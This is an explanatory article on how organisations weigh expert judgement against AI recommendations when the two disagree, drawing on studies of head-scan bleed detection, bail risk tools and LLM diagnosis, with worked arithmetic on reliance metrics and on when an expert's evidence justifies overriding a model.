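# Getting human experts to trust AI recommendations when they disagree with the model

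## What happens when an expert and an AI system disagree?

In medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, organisations increasingly ask an AI system for a recommendation and leave the decision to a trained person. A radiologist reads a head scan that software has already checked for bleeding. A judge setting bail looks at a computed risk score. The person and the system usually agree, and then it hardly matters who has the final say. Disagreements are difficult because someone has to choose between two answers before anyone knows which is right.

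*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) with a commercial program, Aidoc, on 2,153 emergency head scans at Geneva University Hospitals. One resident read a scan as clear although it showed a 12-millimetre bleed in the brain tissue, which Aidoc had flagged. The resident never saw the flag because the researchers kept the program's output in a separate archive. A senior radiologist found the bleed when checking the report.

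If the residents had seen Aidoc's flags, they would have faced an awkward choice. They missed 12 bleeds during the three-month study, and Aidoc flagged 6 of them. But it also flagged 101 scans with no bleed, where it had picked out calcium deposits, thickened membranes or flaws in the image. Of the roughly 100 scans that Aidoc flagged and a resident thought were clear, about six showed a bleed. A resident who dismissed all of these flags would have been right about 94% of the time but would have missed the six bleeds that Aidoc caught.

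A bleed inside the skull is an emergency, and the patient's outcome depends on quick treatment. The doctor also has a legal worry. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an "AI penalty" in research on jurors, in which a radiologist who missed something that an AI system found was harder to defend. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 American radiologists who used a bleed-detection tool, and 32% said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode its recommendation.

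False alarms take up working time that the employer pays for. One study in the 2025 *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found a median delay of 1 minute 14 seconds per wrongly flagged scan. At that rate, Geneva's 101 false flags would have taken up only about two hours in three months. Radiologists may see the delay differently, since a third of those surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues said the extra time outweighed the tool's benefits.

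### Who recommends and who decides

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for a person who receives an AI recommendation and can override it. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without such a person. A pilot project in Utah that renews prescriptions with a chatbot-based system comes close to this, and physicians' associations have objected to the loss of human oversight. At the other extreme, an expert working alone gets no recommendation and has only their own errors to guard against.

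The argument for pairing an expert with an AI system is that each will catch the other's mistakes, but this does not happen automatically. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

Experts who formally have the final say may not have it in practice. Euronews (2025) and later Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. A hospital system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a newly arrived patient with very low blood pressure, and protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart examined her, found a dialysis catheter, and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. By Hart's account, the charge nurse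 said to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument changed the treatment. The software had only made a recommendation, but the protocol turned it into an order, so Hart had to defy a superior to use clinical judgement.

### A thousand cases

A simple calculation shows how much it can matter who has the final say. Suppose an expert and a model each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The expert gets 800 right and the model gets 900 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is as accurate on the cases the expert gets wrong as on the others. The model is then right in 720 of the expert's 800 correct cases and 180 of the expert's 200 wrong ones. That leaves 80 cases that only the expert gets right and 20 that both get wrong.

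| Expert's own answer | Model's answer | Cases | Effect of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | None, if the expert keeps the shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Switching to the model corrects an error |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Switching to the model creates an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | None, because the agreement hides the error |

The expert and the model disagree in 260 cases, and the expert can improve or worsen the model's results only in those cases. An expert who always follows the model makes 900 correct decisions, and one who always ignores it makes 800. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives 850 on average, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the model alone. Choosing the right side every time gives 980. In the remaining 20 cases, the expert and the model agree on the wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second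 look.

Real scans show the same concentration. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three programs on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital that two radiologists had already read. Both radiologists and all three programs found no bleed on 3,517 scans (90%). The researchers accepted those scans as clear without checking them again, so a bleed that all five missed, which would belong in the bottom row of the table, would not appear in their figures.

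Disagreements also turned out differently in Stockholm than in Geneva. The best of the three programs, again Aidoc, caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed and raised 39 false alarms. When it flagged a scan that the first radiologist had called clear, it was right at least three times in ten, compared with about one time in seventeen in Geneva. Experts therefore can't assume that flags will be as reliable at one hospital as at another.

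Expert and model errors may not be independent. In Geneva the program missed 16% of all bleeds but half of the twelve that residents missed, probably because small, faint bleeds are hard for both. When errors overlap like this, the expert can correct fewer of the model's mistakes. If expert and model were both wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases instead of 20, with their separate scores unchanged, they would disagree in only 180, and choosing the right answer every time they disagreed would yield 940 correct answers. By contrast, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a 2025 study at several centres, found no overlap between the 12 bleeds that radiologists missed and the 45 that the software missed.

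When an expert and an AI system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, but when there are three possible diagnoses, both can be wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Experts' trust in a model may not match how they act on its advice, though people often describe the problem as one of trust. Trust is an attitude, roughly an expectation that the model will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, whereas reliance is the act of taking its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

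In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 51% of radiologists said they trusted the AI tool when it agreed with them, and 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Their trust was therefore highest when the tool gave them no reason to change their reading. A questionnaire can measure these attitudes, but not how often the radiologists actually changed a reading after the tool flagged something.

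Three further terms describe what the expert does with a given recommendation:

- **Over-reliance** is following the model when it is wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting the model when it is right.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Relying more on AI can bring both gains and losses. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 30 clinicians read 150 head scans unaided and then, after a two-week break, read them again with an AI tool. With the tool, the clinicians caught 89.7% of seriously abnormal scans, up from 82.8%, but correctly passed 78.9% of normal scans, down from 84.5%. That drop is consistent with their accepting some of the tool's false flags.

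Guo and colleagues object to definitions that depend on hindsight. If the expert with the 1,000 cases knows that the model is usually better but cannot tell which recommendations are bad, the best available policy is to follow the model in all 260 disputes. That policy still produces 80 instances of over-reliance, and a researcher who counted them might conclude that the expert should follow the model less, which would make the results worse.

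Their alternative compares the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer with the share in which a perfectly rational person would adopt it, given the same information. This separates two faults that a count of errors combines. A person may follow the model too often or too rarely, or may follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. An expert who sides with the model in 180 of the 260 disagreements gets 980 decisions right if the model is right in all 180, and about 869 if the expert picks the 180 at random.

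The objection is sound as a warning against blaming experts for over-reliance. Over-reliance here means following advice that turned out to be wrong, which even a sensible expert will sometimes do. The case-by-case terms are still useful for counting, as long as the counts of over-reliance and under-reliance are read together.

### Two measures

Schemmer and colleagues turned the case-by-case definitions into two rates. They ask a person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. They exclude cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because a person who keeps that answer may have ignored the advice.

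**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the fraction of cases in which the person switched to the model's advice, among those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is how often people keep their initial answer when it is right and the model is wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal for both. In the example of 1,000 cases they determine the final score, as long as the expert never abandons an answer that the model shares:

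correct decisions = 720 + (180 × RAIR) + (80 × RSR)

An expert who always follows the model has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and finishes the example with 900. An expert who scores equally on both measures has to exceed 69% on each to beat the model working alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates at about 64% in 46 physicians. An expert with those rates would finish the example with 887.

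Either rate can mislead on its own, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and arranged for half of the AI advice to be wrong. The 100 participants who received advice without explanations had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. This means they rejected wrong advice 72% of the time and correct advice 70% of the time, so they were mostly just keeping their own answers. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rejection rates give little support for that.

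Adding the two rates gives a quick check of whether people can tell good advice from bad. The sum is 1 for anyone who follows advice at a fixed rate regardless of its quality, including people who always or never follow it. The hotel-review participants' sum was 1.01. The physicians' was 1.29, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

There is still little evidence on how appropriately experts rely on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR), but 20 of the 22 tested lay people, often on tasks in which they had no expertise. Most of the experiments also recorded participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice, which many workplaces do not do. If experts see the recommendation together with the case, their employer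 has no record of what they would have answered unaided and so cannot calculate RAIR or RSR.

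## How can an organisation tell whether the model is better than its experts?

Siding with a model in most disagreements makes sense only if the model is right more often than the expert. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI, using formulas simple enough to work out on paper. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula forecast the same thing, such as who would pass a training course or break parole. The professionals clearly beat the formula in at most one study.

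*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies of health and behaviour. It classed a prediction as mechanical if a fixed rule combined the facts, and clinical if a person weighed them by judgement. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

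By the count most favourable to the formulas, clinicians did better in only eight of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) attributes those eight results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. But more information did not always help clinicians. Grove and colleagues found that they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews.

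### Current models against practising professionals

Language models can now read a patient's notes and suggest a diagnosis, which no formula in those studies could do. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, using the records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave the same text to two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) and to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Each listed likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess who had written each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

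The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and their records held the least information. By the time they were admitted, it led the better physician by two patients out of 76, which could easily be luck. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the study tested second opinions, not real-time decisions or patient care. However, OpenAI has since released much stronger models than o1.

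A reader given a finished record also doesn't have to decide what to test, which is a large part of a doctor's job. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain so that a model starts with the arrival notes and is charged for each test result it requests. Physicians and ten freely downloadable models, none among the strongest available, worked through 400 of the visits. The newer models could exceed the physicians' accuracy, but even the best model was right on only about half of the visits.

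Wu and colleagues also counted missed emergencies, such as heart attacks and torn aortas. The models missed between 24% and 45% of them. Among models working from text alone, the one with the highest overall score missed 30%, and one that scored slightly lower missed 24.5%. A hospital choosing between these two by overall score would have picked the one that missed more emergencies.

The most striking gaps between AI and doctors come from simulated cases. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians. Microsoft's researchers built their test from published case reports. Wu and colleagues note that doctors choose such cases for their teaching value and write the reports after they know the diagnosis. In a pilot described in *Towards Expert-level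 Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), Google's AMIE system scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis in video consultations, against 76% for primary care physicians. The patients were actors and the scoring was automated.

Models do not always outperform experts. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (2025), a randomised trial, doctors interpreting electrical tests of nerves and muscles scored 0.94 out of 1 both with and without AI help, while the AI alone scored 0.70. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 hard cases from real patients, and they passed only 21% of the time. A low score like that shows little about whether doctors are better than the AI unless doctors attempt the same cases.

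### Who decided what was correct?

Every accuracy figure depends on someone deciding which answers are right. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) spent 11 months watching managers at a leading health-care organisation try out five AI tools, as they report in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. All five tools came with impressive figures, but several did extremely badly in the organisation's own pilots.

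Vendors often quote a model's AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers calculate it against labels known as the "ground truth". If the labels are poor, a high AUC means only that the model reproduces them well.

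One of the tools sorted mammograms into likely cancer and likely benign, and it had beaten every radiologist in its developers' test. The managers then found that the labels were the opinions of a panel of radiologists who had looked at a single mammogram for each patient, the same image the tool received. The profession's own standard is a biopsy or, failing that, a much longer investigation with repeated images, a physical examination and the patient's history. The test showed that the tool could match a panel's opinion of one image, but did not show that it could find cancer. The managers decided to develop a new tool with better labels.

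Labels based on opinion can also favour the experts. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared a model's advice for 101 patients with the decisions of a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. The model matched the board in 76% of cases, and an independent specialist matched it in 90%. This measure treats the board as always right, so a model with better judgement would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with the board.

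Agreement is even weaker evidence when the experts have seen the model's answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians who had access to the AI's list of diagnoses chose one from it 84% of the time.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Using real outcomes as labels avoids relying on opinion, but the experts' own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it lends.

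Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants with similar files, and a model rates them all as low risk. At the hearings the judge notices something worrying about 50 of them and detains those. Of the 150 released, 15 commit a new crime, a rate of 10%, and the model's rating looks sound. But if 25 of the 50 detained would also have offended, the true rate for all 200 is 20%. An analyst who checked only the released defendants would overrate the model and give the judge no credit for spotting those 25.

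*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly solves this problem using bail records from New York City. Some judges there release far more people than others, although they receive similar mixes of defendants. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They had an algorithm pick the riskiest of these for detention until the detention rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared the behaviour of the people the algorithm would have left free with that of the people the stricter judge released, so they never had to guess how someone in jail would have behaved.

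With further modelling, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce misconduct before trial, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in misconduct. Both figures come from simulations that assume the lenient and strict judges had similar defendants.

### Different cases, different results

A model can also be accurate in a fair test but disappoint in a particular workplace. Aidoc's flags were much more reliable in Stockholm than in Geneva, and part of such a gap can come from how common bleeds are at each hospital. Suppose a program catches 90% of bleeds and correctly passes 95% of clear scans. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it raises 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so two flags in three are right. In a hospital where only 10 in 1,000 show a bleed, it raises 9 correct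 flags and about 50 false ones, so fewer than one in six is right. Its overall accuracy is about 95% in both hospitals.

Test cases may also include information that staff don't have when they must decide. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), ten language models averaged 91% when they received the complete case, but 74% when they had to gather the evidence as they went. A hospital that wants advice when patients arrive should expect a score closer to 74%.

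### Testing the model on local cases

An organisation can deal with many of these problems by testing the model on its own cases before staff start using it. A sound test goes roughly as follows.

1. Settle what will count as correct before looking at any results. It might be a biopsy, a later scan or a repaid loan. If only expert opinion is available, ask several experts and give them more information than the staff and the model had.

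2. Run the model on every new case for a fixed period and hide its output from staff. This is shadow running, and the Geneva researchers did it with Aidoc. Keep the blurred scans and incomplete files in the test, because the model will meet them later.

3. Have the experts record their answers as part of their normal work, before anyone shows them the model's.

4. Send the disagreements to reviewers who don't know which answer came from the model. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, which came from one of two models or from the clinician who had treated the patient, and they marked what was wrong or missing. Add a random sample of cases in which expert and model agreed, since both may be wrong.

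5. Count missed conditions and false alarms separately, for the experts as well as the model, and weigh them by the harm that each does. A single accuracy figure treats a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as equal.

6. Break the results down by type of case, by site and by expert. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the Boston study lacked such an analysis, so nobody knows whether o1's errors fell mainly on elderly patients or those who don't speak English. Averages can also hide individual experts who beat the model, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found some among bail judges.

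Shadow running is hard to justify if nobody reviews the cases where the model flags something dangerous that the expert has cleared. A hospital can have a reviewer check those cases the same day, after the expert has recorded an answer.

The test also has to run long enough to collect plenty of disagreements, because cases on which the expert and the model agree cannot show which is better. Suppose the model is right in 60% of yes-or-no disagreements. With only 20 disagreements, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if the expert and the model were equally good. With 100 disagreements the chance is about 6%, and with 200 it is below 1%. If the two disagree in a tenth of cases, collecting 200 disagreements takes 2,000 cases. Comparing them on one group of patients takes about 2,000 cases from that group alone.

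Shadow running compares the expert alone with the model alone, so it doesn't show how well they would do together. Testing that requires showing experts the model's advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* had clinicians diagnose ear images, see the AI's answer and then give a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with 33 of those 46 correct diagnoses, so counting only disagreements would have missed most of the harm.

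### A randomised test of a bail tool

Recording an expert's answer before and after the advice works for ear images because a reviewer can establish the right diagnosis, but it does not solve the selective labels problem in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for decisions with this problem. The organisation must randomly choose, case by case, whether the expert sees the recommendation. The recommendation must also affect the outcome only through the expert's decision. This would not hold if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores.

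They applied it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature, with no money down, or demands cash bail. The researchers count two kinds of error. A wrongful release is a signature release after which the person commits a new crime. Unnecessary bail is a demand for cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court can observe wrongful releases but not unnecessary bail, because it never learns what the person would have done. The total harm is:

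harm = share wrongly released + (ℓ × share given unnecessary bail)

Here ℓ is a value judgement about how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrongful release. If ℓ is 1, the two are equally bad and the harm equals the error rate.

The researchers can measure how much the tool changes the share given unnecessary bail, even though they can't measure the share itself. If the judge works alone in 1,000 randomly assigned cases and sees the tool's recommendation in another 1,000, both groups will contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people gets either a signature release, which the court can observe, or unnecessary bail. If 480 people are released and stay out of trouble in the first group and 500 in the second, unnecessary bail must have fallen by 20, whatever its total. If wrongful releases rose from 160 to 165, the tool prevented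 a net 15 errors when ℓ is 1.

Comparing the judge with the tool alone is less exact, because the tool never decides a case by itself. When the two agree, their errors are the same. When the tool recommends bail and the judge releases the person, the court can observe the outcome. The outcome is unknown only when the tool recommends release and the judge demands bail. The researchers therefore calculate a range, from the best case for the tool to the worst. The range is narrower when the judge and the tool agree more often.

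The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates risk scores from a person's age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges who did not see the recommendation decided differently from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably change the error rate.

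The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge, with no clear difference in wrongful releases. The judge did better than the tool if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool did not do better than the judge at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, though this is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full case file.

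Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarised the trial's final results for hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The scores influenced decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the court had the tool's output and 58% when it did not. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

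Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it about as often as people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter very few people. The researchers estimated that it would change the behaviour of only about 5%. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would offend could have prevented little crime.

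That estimate also raises a doubt about how the method defines an error. It treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend after a signature release, including someone who would also offend after paying bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the person would do under each option, but accounting for that requires stronger assumptions.

The Dane County results don't refute the New York estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas Dane County adopted a simple scoring system developed with funding from a national foundation. But the New York figures are for decisions that no court has made, and in Dane County real decisions shifted towards the tool's recommendations without any measurable benefit.

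## What does asking "How do you know the AI is wrong?" establish?

Even a model that does well in a fair local test will sometimes recommend something an expert thinks is wrong. If the expert objects, a manager may reply, "How do you know the AI is wrong?" The manager is asking for evidence, but is also implying that because the model has the better record, anyone who disagrees with it has to show that this case is an exception.

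Amazon had a similar rule for its retail managers. The Los Angeles Times (2018), in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, reported that the company handed demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation to algorithms under an initiative called "hands off the wheel". At first managers could easily override the software, for example by ordering more stock than it had forecast when a brand told them about an upcoming marketing blitz. As the forecasts proved accurate, people familiar with the matter said, Amazon discouraged such changes and required managers to justify any they made.

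### The argument from the model's record

The argument is easiest to state for yes-or-no questions, because when the model and the expert disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let m be the model's accuracy, h the expert's accuracy and d the share of cases on which they disagree. Let a be the share of cases that only the model gets right, and b the share that only the expert gets right.

1. Every disagreement falls into one of these two groups, so a + b = d.
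2. Cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so a − b = m − h.
3. Adding the two equations gives 2a = d + (m − h).
4. The model is right in a out of every d disagreements, and dividing by 2d gives:

P(model right | disagreement) = 1/2 + (m − h) / (2d)

The left side is the probability that the model is right, given that it and the expert disagree. It is above one half whenever m is greater than h, so the manager's reasoning is valid on average. The table shows the result for a 90% accurate model and an 80% accurate expert.

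| Share of cases in dispute (d) | Chance that the model is right in a dispute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 67% |
| 26% | 69% |
| 14% | 86% |
| 10% | 100% |

With these accuracies, d cannot go above 30%, where the expert and the model never err on the same case, or below 10%, where the expert never catches an error by the model. The 26% row is the earlier example of 1,000 cases. The model is more likely to be right in a dispute when disputes are rarer, because it gets 100 more of the 1,000 cases right than the expert does, and that whole difference comes from disputes. If there are 140 disputes, the model must be right in 120 of them.

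Experimental data give the manager some support. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases and only the person in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. After seeing the AI's advice, people switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore settled about 52% of disagreements correctly, and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

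The argument needs measured values for m and h, but people sometimes defer to AI without any. Eka Technology's podcast episode *Who am I to argue?* (2026) describes a senior director who let a chatbot write a go-to-market strategy and, when asked why, replied, "Who am I to argue with it?" A chatbot's general ability doesn't show that it can write a better go-to-market strategy than she can.

When there are more than two possible answers, the formula can also overstate how often the model is right in disagreements. Suppose the 1,000 cases were diagnoses, and the expert and the model gave different wrong answers in the 20 cases that both got wrong. They would then disagree in 280 cases, and the model would be right in 64% of them.

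A single value of d can also hide the difference between two kinds of dispute, because a model can do well when experts reject its positive findings and badly when they reject its negative ones, or the reverse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 16% of the tool's positive findings but only 3% of its negative ones. Suppose that in 100 of the 260 disputes the model flagged something that the expert had cleared, and that it was right in 40 of those. With an overall rate of 69%, it would be right in 140 of the other 160, but an expert who dismissed a flag would be right 60% of the time.

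### The broken leg

An average can mislead in a case with an unusual fact, even if it is accurate and covers the right kind of dispute. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells Meehl's best-known example. Past records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of him going near zero, while a formula that doesn't include broken legs will still give 90%.

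The formula's prediction is not a mistake given the data it uses. Recht shows that if predictions are judged by their average success, the best prediction for any person depends only on how often the outcome occurred among people with the same recorded data. Fridays when someone has a broken leg belong to the same group as Fridays when they don't, until someone records broken legs.

Experts can easily think they have found a broken-leg case when they haven't. Suppose 1,000 professors have identical files and 900 of them will go to the cinema. A model that predicts "will go" for everyone is right 900 times. Ten of the professors have broken legs and will stay at home, so an expert who overrules the model only for those ten is right 910 times. But if the expert also overrules it for 90 others who seem tired or busy, and those 90 are as likely to go as anyone else without a broken leg, the expert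 is right only about 836 times, well below the model's 900.

Meehl's comparison between clinicians and formulas assumed that both had the same data, but experts at work often have private information, meaning facts about the case that the model lacks. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart found on his patient in Nevada was close to a true case of Meehl's broken leg, because it was a definite fact that bore directly on whether the fluid would harm her. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models working from medical records also miss how patients walk and answer questions.

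The Rotman School of Management describes research on petrol stations that use AI to set prices, where station managers know things about the local market that are hard to build into an algorithm. In Senior Executive's *When AI and Experience Clash* (2026), Dileep Rai of the publisher Hachette describes a model that recommended low initial stock for new products because similar ones had sold slowly at first. Planners expected more demand because they knew about retailers' commitments, and sales came much closer to their forecast than to the model's.

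### How strong must the expert's evidence be?

In the 1,000-case example, the model is right in 180 disputes and the expert in 80, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 in the model's favour. To overrule the model, the expert needs evidence strong enough to reverse those odds. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the rate at which the evidence appears in disputes the model gets wrong, divided by the rate at which it appears in disputes the model gets right. When the ratio exceeds 2.25, the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

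Suppose experts can name a specific fact the model lacked in 40% of the disputes they get right and 5% of those they get wrong, a likelihood ratio of 8. They can then name such a fact in 32 of the 80 disputes they get right and 9 of the 180 they get wrong. An expert who can name one is therefore right 32 times out of 41, or 78%.

Confidence may be much weaker evidence. If experts feel very sure in 60% of the disputes where they are right and 40% of those where they are wrong, the ratio is only 1.5. Experts who feel very sure are then right in 48 of 120 disputes, so they should still follow the model.

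The evidence also has to go beyond what usually informs the expert's judgement. Doctors normally see whether a patient looks pale, and this helps them reach their usual accuracy of 80%, so it is already included in the odds of 2.25 to 1. A doctor who cites the patient's pallor as a reason to overrule the model is counting it twice, unless this patient looks far worse than most.

A colleague's independent opinion is one source of further evidence. In data from Berger and colleagues, when the AI disagreed with one person, a second person working without AI advice agreed with the first in 47% of cases where the AI was wrong and 29% where it was right. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The odds that the AI was right in these disputes were also about 1.6 to 1, so a colleague who independently agrees with the expert brings the odds to roughly even.

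All of this treats the two possible mistakes as equally harmful. When they are not, the expert should overrule the model if:

likelihood ratio > odds for the model × (harm of wrongly overruling ÷ harm of wrongly following)

Suppose a model labels a scan clear but a doctor suspects a bleed. If wrongly following the model would do five times as much harm as wrongly overruling it, the threshold for overruling it drops from 2.25 to 0.45. The doctor's ordinary judgement is then enough, because having no extra evidence gives a ratio of 1, which is above 0.45. If wrongly overruling the model would do five times as much harm as wrongly following it, the threshold rises to 11.25.

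The same reasoning can favour acting on a flag that is probably false. On the Geneva head scans, when the resident thought a flagged scan was clear, the odds were about 16 to 1 that the flag was wrong. A second look at every such scan would still be worthwhile if missing a bleed is more than 16 times as harmful as an unnecessary second look.

The word "know" in the manager's question therefore sets the wrong standard. An expert can be right to overrule a model without knowing it is wrong, and sometimes even while thinking it is probably right.

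### The question as a management practice

The question is useful as a request for a reason. Edward Morris, who runs the AI company Enigmatica, told Senior Executive that most people assume human judgement is better, but that it isn't always. An expert who has to explain an override may notice that it rests on habit. The answers also help the manager settle disputes. If the manager in the example sides with the expert whenever the expert names a fact the model lacked, and with the model otherwise, 923 of 1,000 decisions are correct, compared with 900 if the manager always follows the model.

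Those 23 extra correct decisions depend on experts speaking up. Amazon's rule put the burden of proof on managers who changed an order, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the push to automate made them reluctant to make changes. If half the experts who could name a missing fact don't mention it, the gain falls to about 12 correct decisions.

More recently, managers in Amazon's warehouses ignored staffing software and asked their superiors to switch off its controls, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. They complained that the software moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them and took no account of individual strengths. Amazon replied that only a few managers had complained, and it reportedly plans stricter controls that will reduce manual overrides. Those controls will help if the managers were acting out of habit, but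 they will do damage if the software misjudges urgency. Amazon could find out by comparing outcomes on similar shifts where managers did and did not follow the software.

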